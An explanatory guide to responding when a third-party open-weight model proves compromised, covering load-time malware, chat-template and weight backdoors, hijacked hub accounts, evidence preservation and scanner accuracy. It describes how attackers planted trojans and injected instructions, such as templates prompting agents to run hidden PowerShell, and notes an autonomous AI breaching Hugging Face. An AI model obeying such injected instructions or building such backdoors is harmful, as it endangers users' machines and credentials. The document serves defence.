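# Responding when an adopted third-party AI model proves compromised

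## Adopted models and the ways they can be compromised

A third-party model is a trained AI model that an organisation uses but did not make. It is usually an open-weight model, which means its publisher lets anyone download the trained files. Organisations usually get these models from a hub, a public site that hosts models for download. The largest hub is Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026. A scan of all of them found five malicious models in one popular file format, but it did not cover other kinds of malicious model.

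An organisation may learn that a model it adopted is malicious, or that the publisher has lost control of it. The organisation then has to establish whether this is true, which of its systems the model has reached and what the model could have done there. It also has to replace the model and warn anyone who relies on it. The model's supplier is upstream, and anyone who uses the model or anything built on it is downstream. A company that sells a product built on someone else's model is both, so it has to act on its supplier's warnings and warn its customers.

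### What a download contains

Most of a download consists of the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. A small configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. As Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains, the loading software first builds a model of those dimensions filled with random numbers, then reads the trained weights into it. Load time, when software reads model files into memory, matters for security because the software may also run code that the files contain.

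A language model works on sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, so the download includes a tokenizer to convert the text. A chat model also needs a prompt template, which most documentation calls a chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that even a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template has to turn a conversation into a single sequence, with markers that show who is speaking. The template is a small program that runs every time someone uses the model.

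Some models have a design that the standard loading software does not support, so their publishers supply Python code along with the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loader runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

Weight files can be dangerous even without any separate code. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saves weights with a Python utility called pickle, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows how easily someone can add an instruction that runs arbitrary Python code. When the victim's program loads the file, it runs the intruder's code and still gets the data it expected. The newer safetensors format prevents this attack by storing the numbers as plain data. Another format, GGUF, packs weights, tokenizer and template into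 a single file.

All these files sit in a repository that keeps past versions. A revision is one exact version, named by its commit hash, a long string of letters and digits. A content hash is computed from a file's bytes, so identical files have identical content hashes regardless of name or location. Users can ask the hub for a particular revision; otherwise they get the main branch, which normally means whatever the publisher uploaded last.

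### From the hub to a product

A careful organisation first puts the model in an internal store, a private server that holds approved software and models. The store can check models as they arrive. *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, a page from Cloudsmith, which sells such stores, gives a rule that refuses any model that Hugging Face's scan has not marked as safe. The rule depends on the accuracy of that scan, and Hugging Face warns that its scan of pickle files is not foolproof.

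Developers' laptops, training machines and the servers that answer customers all get the model from the store, and each may keep its own copy on disk. Engineers also put models into container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. An old image can put the model on a new machine long after someone has deleted it from the store. Some downloads bypass the store entirely, because the command that loads a model from a local folder can also fetch one directly from the hub.

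A single model can end up in hundreds of software projects. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged for faults such as weight files able to run code. It found 3,757 of them named in public source code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. One small model that classifies the sentiment of text appeared in 449 projects, five of which shipped it inside production container images. It also appeared in 82 web applications hosted on Hugging Face. A flag does not prove that anyone has used the file in an attack, and the model named most often was one that Hugging Face made for testing. But the study covered only public code, so it missed the copies that companies hold privately.

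### Derivatives

A derivative is any model made from another. Fine-tuning trains a model further on the user's own data, for example to teach a general model one company's products and tone, and the result is called a fine-tune. An adapter is a small file of weight changes, trained for a similar purpose with less computing power. It works only on top of its base model, which stays unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Quantising stores each weight less precisely so that the model can run on smaller machines, usually with some loss of quality. Converting rewrites a model in another file format. Distilling trains one model to imitate another's output, so it can pick up the other model's behaviour without copying any of its weights.

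On Hugging Face, an uploader can record a model's parent in the `base_model` field. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four recognised relations: fine-tune, adapter, quantised version and merge. A merge can have several parents. Distillation has no label of its own, and a parent that the uploader leaves out does not appear.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used records of this kind to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. One tree begins with a Granite language model from IBM and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 come directly from IBM's model. The makers of the other 128 started from somebody else's derivative and may never have opened IBM's page, so they could easily miss a warning posted there.

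Quantised copies often add another party to the supply chain. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that publishers offer quantised versions in a separate repository. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in practice, the original makers typically release only full-precision weights and leave quantising to the community. A firm that downloads a well-known model as a GGUF file has therefore often downloaded a stranger's repackaged copy, including whatever chat template the stranger put in.

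### Four cases

What the organisation should do depends on which of four things has happened.

In a code compromise, files supplied with the model run an attacker's program on the user's machine. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed the loader to credential-stealing Python files. These files ran before the loader had read any weights. Such a program can take whatever the machine has access to, even if nobody ever prompts the model, and the attacker still has any stolen passwords after the model is deleted.

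In a behavioural compromise, the weights or the prompt template make the model act against its user. The harmful behaviour is a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Fogel and colleagues put backdoors into the templates of eighteen models without changing the weights. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger phrase appeared, and they measured no loss without it. Weights can also carry hidden behaviour, and a safe file format does not protect against it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes such a model as safe to load but malicious to run.

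In a source compromise, an attacker controls the publisher's account or the hub, and nobody can trust files from that source, even if no one has yet found a fault in them. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model hub, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal data and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. An account name can also change hands without a break-in, because Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts, as *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found. Cryptographic signatures help establish where a file came from, but a genuine signature does not make the file safe.

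A withdrawal is the removal of a model by its publisher or hub, for any reason. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that was marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company did not answer questions about why it had removed that version and left similar ones up. Anyone who had built on the model could see that it was gone but had to guess why.

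The cases overlap. Someone who takes over a publisher's account will probably use it to publish something, so a source compromise may bring a code compromise or a backdoor with it. If the hub then removes the model, its users may at first see only a withdrawal. In all four cases the organisation needs to confirm the report, find its copies and tell the people affected. The remaining steps differ:

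| Case | Stop using the model | Replace credentials and rebuild machines | Examine derivatives and past output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compromise | At once | Yes, wherever software loaded the files | Yes; derivatives may carry the same files, and the intruder may have altered other work |
| Behavioural compromise | At once | Only where the model could reach secrets or run commands | Yes, both |
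| Source compromise | At once, for every revision since the takeover | Yes, if a suspect revision may have run code | Yes, for everything made with a suspect revision |
| Withdrawal | Only if the reason calls for it | Not unless a compromise comes to light | Not unless a compromise comes to light |

### An example

In an invented example, a firm whose product drafts replies to customers' enquiries adopted an open-weight model from a hub 120 days ago. Someone took over the publisher's account 45 days ago and uploaded a new revision. The firm's download script was set to fetch the main branch rather than a fixed commit, so 40 days ago it downloaded the intruder's revision without anyone deciding to change models. Loading that revision runs a credential stealer, a program that collects passwords and access keys and sends them to the attacker. The revision may also contain a backdoor, but nobody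 knows yet. Today the firm receives a report that someone has taken over the publisher's account.

The firm holds 18 copies of the model and six derivatives, and it has 40 customers. No one on the staff has a complete list of the copies or can say offhand which revision went into which derivative. The exposure window, which runs from the first fetch of the bad revision until the firm stops using it, is already 40 days long. The firm needs to replace the bad revision with a last known good version, the latest version it has positive reason to trust. The obvious candidate is the revision it adopted 120 days ago, because that was 75 days before the takeover, but the firm still has to check that the takeover date is right.

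### The order of the steps

The firm starts by confirming the report, because the later steps are expensive and will interrupt its customers' work. Meanwhile, it saves the suspect files and the logs. Wiping a machine too early would destroy the best record of what the stealer took. The firm then searches for copies and derivatives, since it cannot switch off a model it has not found. It should stop each copy as soon as it finds it rather than wait for a complete list.

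The firm has to stop using the bad revision before it replaces credentials. If a machine still loads that revision, the stealer will collect the new keys too. The firm should then rotate credentials, which means issuing new secrets and invalidating the old ones, before it repairs the models, because the attacker can use a stolen key at any moment, whereas a fine-tune that has been switched off can wait. It should rebuild the affected machines at the same stage as the rotation, because a clean model would not stay trustworthy for long on a machine that the attacker still controls.

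The firm waits until then to work out which of the six derivatives inherit the fault, return to the last known good version, rebuild what it must and check what the model produced during the exposure window. Notification comes last because customers need facts from the earlier work, such as the dates and whether their data was accessible. The firm may still have to send a first, incomplete notice much sooner, because customers whose credentials were on an affected machine need to change them immediately, and a legal or contractual deadline may fall before the investigation ends.

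## What software vulnerability response supplies, and where models differ

Most of these steps come from software security, where organisations have long dealt with faults in components that others wrote. They have a standard cycle for handling an emergency, and shared tools for naming a fault, finding the component that contains it and telling customers about it. The cycle works for models with little change, but the tools work less well because they rely on a component having a stable name, a meaningful version number and a supplier who can repair it.

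### The incident response cycle

The usual reference for incident response in the United States is SP 800-61, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself.

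Govern covers policy and responsibility. The policy should state, for instance, who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. For a model, it should say who may switch off a feature that customers pay for. The guide also recommends that contracts oblige suppliers to disclose incidents. But a company that downloads an open-weight model usually has only a licence, with no promise from the publisher to warn anyone.

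Identify means knowing what the organisation has and what could go wrong with it. Nelson and colleagues recommend automatically updated inventories of hardware, software and services, and records of where data is kept. A model is easily left out of a software inventory because it is often a folder of files that nobody installed in the usual way.

Protect covers safeguards, of which logs and backups matter most during an incident. Logs record what happened. For a third-party model, the backup is an older revision kept in the organisation's own store.

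The Detect stage begins with monitoring and ends when someone declares an incident, using criteria the organisation set beforehand. Monitoring may miss a backdoor until someone uses its trigger, so the first sign may well be a report from outside. The guide recommends that organisations collect and study such reports quickly.

Response starts with checking that the report is true and estimating how urgent it is. The team then handles incidents in order of risk, regardless of which arrived first. It investigates the cause and looks for signs of the attacker on machines not yet known to be affected, since a superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere. Containment stops the incident from spreading. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, such as malware and hijacked user accounts. Nelson and colleagues warn that if a team delays containment to watch the attacker, the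 attacker could use that time to break into more systems.

Recover means restoring normal service. The team checks a backup for signs of compromise before using it, then checks the restored system before putting it online. It declares the recovery over when the system meets set criteria and writes a report on what happened.

The previous edition put the lessons at the end of the cycle. It came out in 2012, when most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition has organisations apply lessons as soon as they learn them.

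A hijacked model fits this cycle well. One of the guide's example incidents is an attacker compromising a vendor's software, which then goes out to customers. But the guide contains no detailed procedures, because its authors concluded that these change too often and differ too much between technologies for one document to cover. The organisation therefore has to write its own instructions for switching off a model or checking a fine-tune.

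### The cost of finding one component

Log4j is a free component that records what a Java program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. In December 2021 the public learned of a fault that let an attacker run code on a machine by getting a particular piece of text into its logs. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major incidents, describes what followed.

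The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a corrected version within a day of the disclosure, but it was hard to know where to install it. Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, and many organisations did not know they used it because it was in a package inside another product. Common scanning methods often missed it there.

One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work for one person, on protecting its own networks. The figure covers the whole response, including upgrades, and the Board gives no separate figure for the search. It comes from a large department, so it cannot serve as an estimate for a small firm. Some of the work had to be repeated because researchers found four more faults in Log4j before the end of the month. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. The Board expected vulnerable copies to stay in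 use for perhaps a decade or longer.

These teams still had some advantages over anyone searching for a bad model. The fault had a single official name, and from 13 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept a public list of affected products. A copy of Log4j inside another product is also still recognisable as Log4j, whereas a fine-tuned model may contain no file that matches its parent's.

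### Advisories and identifiers

An advisory is a public notice that describes a fault, lists the affected versions and explains what to do. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier gives the fault a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. The first Log4j fault is CVE-2021-44228. The foundation behind Log4j could assign this number itself because the CVE programme authorises some organisations to do so for their own products. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is a database and a record format that links each fault to exact package names and versions. A program can then compare an organisation's list of components with the database.

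A malicious component fits this system awkwardly because a vulnerability is normally a mistake that an attacker exploits, while a malicious component does what its author intended. In 2024 a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used across Linux systems, still received a CVE number, CVE-2024-3094, which covers releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. For packages that were malicious from the start, the Open Source Security Foundation keeps a separate collection of OSV records, whose identifiers begin with "MAL".

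A malicious model may get an identifier, but a responder should not count on one or wait for it. A hijacked repository of a respected model resembles the xz case, so there is a reasonable argument for a CVE. A fake upload, such as the Llama imitation that JFrog found, is closer to a malicious package. The OSV format could describe either, because it can refer to individual Git commits and Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories. Even with such a record, many scanners would miss the model because they read lists of installed packages, which don't include it.

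A news story about a malicious model may mention a CVE for other software, usually the library that loads the model. Updating the library fixes that vulnerability, but the model is still malicious.

Without an official identifier, the organisation has to make its own from the repository name, the commit hash and the content hashes of the files. The firm in the example needs the hashes because the revision it adopted 120 days ago and the intruder's revision have the same repository name.

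### Why a version number does not describe a derivative

Software version numbers usually show which release is newer. When the Log4j team fixed the first fault in version 2.15.0, anyone with an earlier release of Log4j 2 knew they had to upgrade. A commit hash identifies a model revision exactly, but nobody can tell from two hashes which revision is newer or which is safe.

The problem is worse for derivatives. Whoever makes a fine-tune gives it a new name and its own version numbers, which count only the maker's releases. If the firm in the example trained versions 1.3 and 1.4 of a fine-tune a month apart, one could come from the good revision and the other from the intruder's, and the version numbers wouldn't show the difference. The firm can tell which is which only if someone recorded the parent's commit hash at the time of training.

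Content hashes do not fill this gap. Fine-tuning and quantising both change the weights, so the new file's hash differs from its parent's whether or not the parent's backdoor remains. An adapter's file, by contrast, can stay the same while the base model underneath it changes, so one adapter version can behave well on one machine and badly on another.

### Bills of materials and VEX

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their suppliers and versions. After the Log4j vulnerability, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended better tools for making and using such lists. Bills of materials also exist for models and can help find copies of a compromised model.

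A bill of materials can cause false alarms, because a product may contain a faulty component without ever running the faulty part. VEX, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, deals with this. It is a standard way for a supplier to tell customers, in a form that software can read, whether a particular fault affects a particular product. There are four possible statuses, and the firm in the example could use all of them:

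| VEX status | Meaning for software | When it would apply to the firm's product |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | The supplier does not know yet | Today, because nobody has traced which revision each copy contains |
| Affected | The fault affects the product and customers should act | Any release that uses the bad revision, or a derivative of it that nobody has cleared |
| Not affected | The fault is absent or cannot do harm in this product | A release whose models all come from revisions older than the takeover |
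| Fixed | The release contains a repair | A release rebuilt from the last known good version |

A supplier who claims that a product is not affected should give a reason, for example that the product never runs the faulty code. This can work for a code compromise such as a malicious Python file, if the product always loads the model with `trust_remote_code` turned off. The same argument is much harder to make about a backdoor in the weights, because the product uses those weights to produce its answers, and a supplier who does not know the trigger cannot show that no customer will ever type it.

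A VEX status also describes a release as it is now. "Fixed" would be true of the firm's rebuilt product, but a customer who read only that status would not learn that a stealer may have taken a password five weeks earlier, or that the old release may have drafted bad replies. The firm has to tell customers about those things separately.

### Removal from a registry

Software registries are public sites that distribute packages, much as hubs distribute models. The staff of npm, the main registry for JavaScript, usually replace a malicious package with a harmless placeholder under the same name, so later installs get the placeholder and the attacker cannot register the name again. PyPI, the registry for Python, can quarantine a suspect project, which stops people from installing it while administrators investigate.

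Neither measure affects copies that people have already downloaded. The same is true of models, whose copies can be harder to notice. If a hub removes a model, a script that downloads it will fail and somebody will probably ask why, but a server that loads the model from a local folder or an internal store will keep running as normal.

Model users may also get less information than software users, as happened when the GLM-5.3 version was removed without explanation. If someone else takes the name of a deleted account, an old download script could fetch that person's model from the same address. An organisation should therefore block the name in its own systems even after the hub has removed the files.

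### When there is no patch

A software patch replaces the faulty lines of a program and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor in a model may be spread across many of its weights, and there is no reliable way to find and correct them.

Some Log4j users had no patch at first either, because they were waiting for the supplier of a larger product that contained Log4j to release one. The Board lists the stopgaps they used, several of which have counterparts for models.

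Some teams restricted outgoing network traffic from vulnerable machines. This also helps against a credential stealer, which has to send out the keys it steals, but it doesn't protect keys that have already been sent. Others deleted the one file that contained the faulty Log4j code. With a model, the organisation could delete the publisher's Python files or replace the chat template with one it trusts. This removes a known danger, but an intruder who changed those files could also have changed the weights.

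Teams also set up filters to block requests that looked like attacks. A filter can block a backdoor's trigger only if defenders know the trigger, which the attacker has good reason to keep secret. As a last resort, teams took machines off the network. This works just as well for a model server, but the service is lost.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists several options for a lasting repair. The organisation can replace the model, go back to a known good version, retrain the model on data it has checked, or keep the model for limited use in an isolated environment. Output filters and closer monitoring are temporary safeguards.

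A company that adopted someone else's model can seldom retrain it, because it lacks the original training data and the computing power. Going back to an earlier revision usually takes the least work, but the company must have kept that revision and must know when the compromise began. Switching to a replacement model requires neither, but the company then has to redo its fine-tuning and testing.

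### What the AI playbooks add

Two groups have tried to write the AI procedures that NIST left out. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, adds AI tasks to each of NIST's six functions in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Useful additions for anyone who adopts models include keeping an inventory of datasets, model files and prompts, and deciding who may put new weights into production.

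The framework's advice on containment mostly concerns attacks that arrive through a model's input. It suggests emergency prompt filters, limits on the number of requests and blocks on particular users. For a basic language model, it adds content filtering and a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random. None of these measures would stop a credential stealer that runs when the model loads, before anyone has sent a prompt. The advice to disable an agent's tools is more useful here, because a backdoored model can do less damage if it cannot send emails or run commands. The advice to copy the weights before containment begins is also useful, in case the suspect version later disappears from the hub.

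The Coalition for Secure AI divides eradication into repairs to data, models, deployment and output. To repair a model, the team returns to a secure version and strengthens its guardrails, the rules and filters that limit what it can do. The team then tries to reproduce the attack to make sure that it no longer works. It cannot do this for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. The team also has to work out which version is secure and what to do about models built on the compromised one.

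The framework includes six sample playbooks. They deal with:

- poisoned training data
- prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads
- false entries in an agent's memory
- poisoned labels in a document search system
- theft of cloud credentials through a server's metadata service
- an attack that combines poisoned memory and poisoned search

None of them begins with a report that a third-party model is compromised. The one on training data is the closest match for a backdoor, but it calls for scanning a dataset the company probably does not have. It ends once a person has reviewed the results and includes no steps for containing or replacing the model.

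OWASP comes closer, with one chapter on supply chains and another on model providers. The supply chain chapter is mainly for organisations that develop models. The provider chapter is for those that use a model through an API, where the model runs on the provider's machines. A company that downloads open weights and runs them itself fits neither group exactly and needs parts of both chapters.

For a model developed in-house, the containment steps in OWASP's supply chain chapter are to remove the container, disable the model's endpoints and disconnect its server. The chapter lists replacing secrets only for models supplied through an API, so if the firm in the example followed the in-house steps, the keys the attacker stole would still work. A different OWASP chapter, on attacks against AI systems, does recommend replacing all secrets used during the exposure window. The instruction to reassess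 everything the model produced while compromised is in the provider chapter, but a company that runs the model itself needs it just as much.

OWASP advises revoking access to suspect weights and their fine-tuned variants, and clearing tampered files from registries and build caches. That is a sensible first move, but the responder still has to decide which variants have inherited the fault and which can safely return to service.

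The guide also recommends asking the vendor for written confirmation that the problem is fixed. A commercial supplier may well agree, but the publisher of a free model may be one person with no obligation to reply. If an intruder has taken over the publisher's account, the reply could come from the intruder.

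## Confirming the report and preserving evidence

When a report arrives, the organisation has to work out which files and revisions the report concerns, whether it holds any of them, and which of the four cases it faces. Before it has the answers, it often has to decide whether to keep the model running. It also needs to copy the evidence before anyone, including its own staff, deletes it.

### Reading the report

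Security researchers tend to send the most useful reports. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the repository, the name and size of the malicious file, the times of all twelve commits and the internet address that the malware contacted. Anyone who holds the file can check most of this in minutes. The report also points out a mismatch that takes no expertise to notice, which is that the configuration described a model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes.

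A good report also explains which actions put users at risk. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) names the scripts that infected Windows machines when run, so people who had only downloaded the files could tell that their risk was different.

Other reports contain less. A hub scanner usually just labels a file. A publisher may announce that it has lost control of its account, but an intruder could post a false announcement from the same account, so the organisation should check through another channel, such as an email address it noted when it adopted the model. Sometimes the first sign comes from monitoring. *Malicious ML Model Report* describes finding a harmful model in May 2026 by watching what it did as it ran, and offers Hugging Face a record of the model's requests to the operating system. A company that sees an unexpected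 outgoing connection each time a model loads has the same kind of evidence.

Some reports are wrong. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte file as malicious. The file's owner replied that it was a labelled demonstration of a bug in a program that reads GGUF files, and the user admitted reporting it without checking.

The claim in the report usually points to one of the four cases and to a quick first check:

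| What the report claims | Likely case | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A file runs a program when software loads it | Code compromise | Compare content hashes, then read the file without loading it |
| The model misbehaves, perhaps only on a trigger | Behavioural compromise | Read the prompt template, then try the trigger on an isolated machine |
| Someone has taken over the account or the hub | Source compromise | Ask the publisher through another channel and list every revision since the takeover |
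| The model has disappeared | Withdrawal | Look for a notice, then ask the publisher and the hub |

In the example, the firm's download log shows that its script fetched a new commit hash five days after the reported takeover. That is enough to take the report seriously, although the firm doesn't yet know what is in the files.

### Why the exact revision matters

A repository's name may cover both harmless and dangerous versions of a model, as with the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found among Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a count of 2,807 a day later. The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads,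 and one person may download a file several times. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

The method was not entirely new, since Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* then surveyed about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face as of January 2026 and found no malicious template. To save time, however, the survey read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, and Mir2k hid its malware at the end of the file.

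The header of a GGUF file records where the weights end, and the usual loading software ignores anything after that point. Mir2k put a Windows trojan there, which steals passwords and gives an attacker remote control of the machine. Loading the model does not start the trojan. The altered chat template instructs the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copies and runs that line, it extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it.

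Mir2k did not publish all of this at once. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the two files went up on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that Mir2k replaced both templates twice on 26 November. Each repository therefore offered three versions within a few days:

| Version | Trojan in the file | Chat template |
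|---|---|---|
| Original upload | Yes | Clean |
| First change on 26 November | Yes | Prints a command that looks for the model at one fixed place in the Downloads folder |
| Second change, about nine hours later | Yes | Prints a command that searches the user's whole profile for the model |

A team with the original upload could run the model, see ordinary answers and conclude that the report was false, even though the trojan was on its disk. Searching only for the newest hash would also miss earlier downloads, because each change to the template gave the GGUF file a new content hash.

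The version also determines how much work follows. A team that only had the original upload never saw the PowerShell command, so it has little reason to think the trojan ran. It still should not keep the file, because the last version of the command extracts whatever is at the end of the largest GGUF file it finds, and that file could be an old copy. A team with either later version has to find out whether anyone ran the command.

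The three timdedid models were identical and targeted AI agents, programs that let a model use tools. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run PowerShell. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown. A team that used one of these models should therefore check its agents' command logs. It should also search for the model file by hash as well as by name, because KIberblick found the same file on Ollama, another model distribution site, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

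### Suspending the model before the answer is known

Suspending the model over a false report would leave 40 customers without a service for no reason. But if the report is true and the firm waits, the stealer runs again whenever a machine loads the model, the attacker has longer to use the stolen keys, and engineers may build another derivative from the bad revision.

The firm can use a rough calculation to decide whether to suspend the model. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *H* the extra harm from one more day of use if it is true, and *C* the cost of a one-day pause. Suspending is cheaper when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If a pause would cost the firm $4,000 a day and another day of exposure would cost $80,000, it should suspend when it thinks the report has more than a 5% chance of being true. Its log already matches the reported dates, so the chance is clearly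 higher than that, and the firm does not need a precise estimate.

The balance depends on what the model does. A model that sorts internal documents on a machine with no network access can do little further harm in a day. *C* may be high enough to justify waiting if an outage could hurt people, but the organisation should then look for a substitute at once.

Some precautions are easy enough to take before the organisation has confirmed the report. It can stop scripts from downloading new revisions, and it can tell staff not to load the model or restart a server that is running it. A restart would erase the machine's memory, which investigators may need, and would run the malicious code again if that code runs when the model loads. If the organisation suspects that malware is still active on the machine, it should disconnect the machine from the network and leave it switched on.

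The decision has to hold for as long as the claim takes to check. Comparing hashes takes minutes, but a claim about a backdoor may never be settled, so waiting for proof could mean using the model indefinitely. The organisation should set a deadline and decide in advance what it will do if the claim is still unsettled by then.

### Evidence to copy before anything is deleted

Advice on deleting a compromised model varies with the audience. ThreatRoundup advises people who downloaded one of the five models to delete it and then look for traces of the trojan, which is reasonable for someone with one home computer. KIberblick advises companies to delete nothing until they know whether they need the file as evidence. An organisation should follow KIberblick's advice, if only because it needs the file to establish which version it had.

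It can't rely on the hub to keep a copy either. ThreatRoundup reported that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories of the attacker behind the fake Llama model that JFrog found, on the day the model appeared. That protects other users, but anyone who planned to examine the repository later would have been too late.

The organisation should save:

- **The report**, with the time it arrived and any correspondence with the sender.
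- **The repository**, at every revision the organisation may have used, including the configuration, Python files, templates, commit history and model page. If the files refer to a script elsewhere on the internet, an investigator should try to save that too.
- **The copies in use**, taken from servers, caches and container images, because they may differ from what the hub now offers.
- **Content hashes** of every file, computed when the copy is made, so that anyone can later show that the evidence has not changed.
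- **Logs** of downloads, program starts, outgoing connections, use of credentials and commands run by agents. Many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks, so someone should turn off automatic deletion on the first day.
- **Memory images** of machines that may still be running malicious code. A memory image is a copy of everything in a computer's working memory. It can contain keys and decrypted programs that were never on the disk, and it is lost when the machine shuts down.
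- **Prompts and outputs** from the exposure window, which the organisation will need when it checks the model's past work.

The order of evidence collection matters because the contents of memory are lost first. KIberblick warns against simply ending the Mir2k trojan's process. The trojan marks itself as critical to the system, so ending it crashes Windows, which could destroy the contents of memory before anyone has copied them.

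Investigators should copy model files with an ordinary file transfer and never by loading the model, which could run the malicious code. They should keep one copy in read-only storage, record who made it and when, and work on a second copy. They should also limit access to the evidence, since logs and memory images often contain passwords and customers' messages.

The firm in the example begins with the production server it knows about. It takes a memory image, disconnects the server, and copies the disk and the logs. The firm's download log goes back only 60 days. This covers the whole exposure window, but the entry for the bad revision would have been gone in another three weeks.

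A log search that finds no trace of an attack is weak evidence that none occurred. The malware may have hidden its activity, or the machine may never have recorded the relevant events.

### What a scan can settle

Running a scanner is a quick and obvious next step. Most model scanners examine pickle files, which remain common. *DITTO* (2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

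A static scanner reads a file without running it and looks for potentially dangerous instructions. A runtime scanner loads the file in a controlled environment and monitors what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compared its own runtime scanner, ModelShield, with three others on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. *PickleBall* (2025), which assembled those files, had already tested two scanners on them.

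| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | 5 of 84 (6%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
| ModelScan | *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | 9 of 84 (11%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
| ModelScan | *PickleBall* | 9 of 84 (11%) | None |
| ModelShield | *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | 37 of 84 (44%) | None |
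| ModelTracer | *PickleBall* | 40 of 84 (48%) | None |
| Fickling | *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | 82 of 84 (98%) | 252 of 252 (100%) |

One of the files labeled malicious turned out to have no malicious content, so every scanner's true number of misses may be one lower. The two tests of ModelScan also gave different results for false alarms, possibly because the scanner's version changed between them. This is a good reason to record the version with each scan result. ModelShield missed 23 files because they did nothing malicious while it was monitoring them. DITTO, a newer static scanner, missed none of 92 malicious models, but its developers also assembled the test set.

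A false alarm rate of 6% matters most when an organisation scans all its files. Suppose 10 of 10,000 files are malicious. A scanner with ModelScan's error rates in the 2026 test would catch about nine of them and also flag about 630 harmless files, so only about one alarm in seventy would be real. Such an alarm justifies a closer look but would rarely justify shutting down a product on its own.

A clean result has limits too. If the firm thought a report had a 50% chance of being true, a clean scan at the same error rates would lower this to about 10%, which is still above the 5% at which the firm should suspend the model. The calculation assumes that the attack resembles those in the test, but attackers can run free scanners themselves and change a file until nothing flags it. The malicious command in the fake Qwen2 model was in readable text, yet every scanner on Hugging Face either showed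 "No issue" or had not finished. The attacker had packed the file in an old PyTorch format that PyTorch could still read but the scanners could not.

The hub's overall label can hide this kind of gap. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face labelled two malicious test models "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format, and labelled harmless models "Unsafe" because they used a feature that lets a model include custom code. Before relying on a label, the organisation should find out which scanners could read the file.

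Comparing revisions often gives a clearer answer. The firm compares its copy of the revision it adopted 120 days ago with the intruder's revision, file by file. The tokenizer is identical, but the weights and one of the publisher's Python files have changed. An engineer reads the new Python code without running it and finds that it collects passwords and access keys and sends them to an unfamiliar address. This confirms that the code was compromised, but the change in the weights still needs an explanation.

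### When the weights match but the wrapper does not

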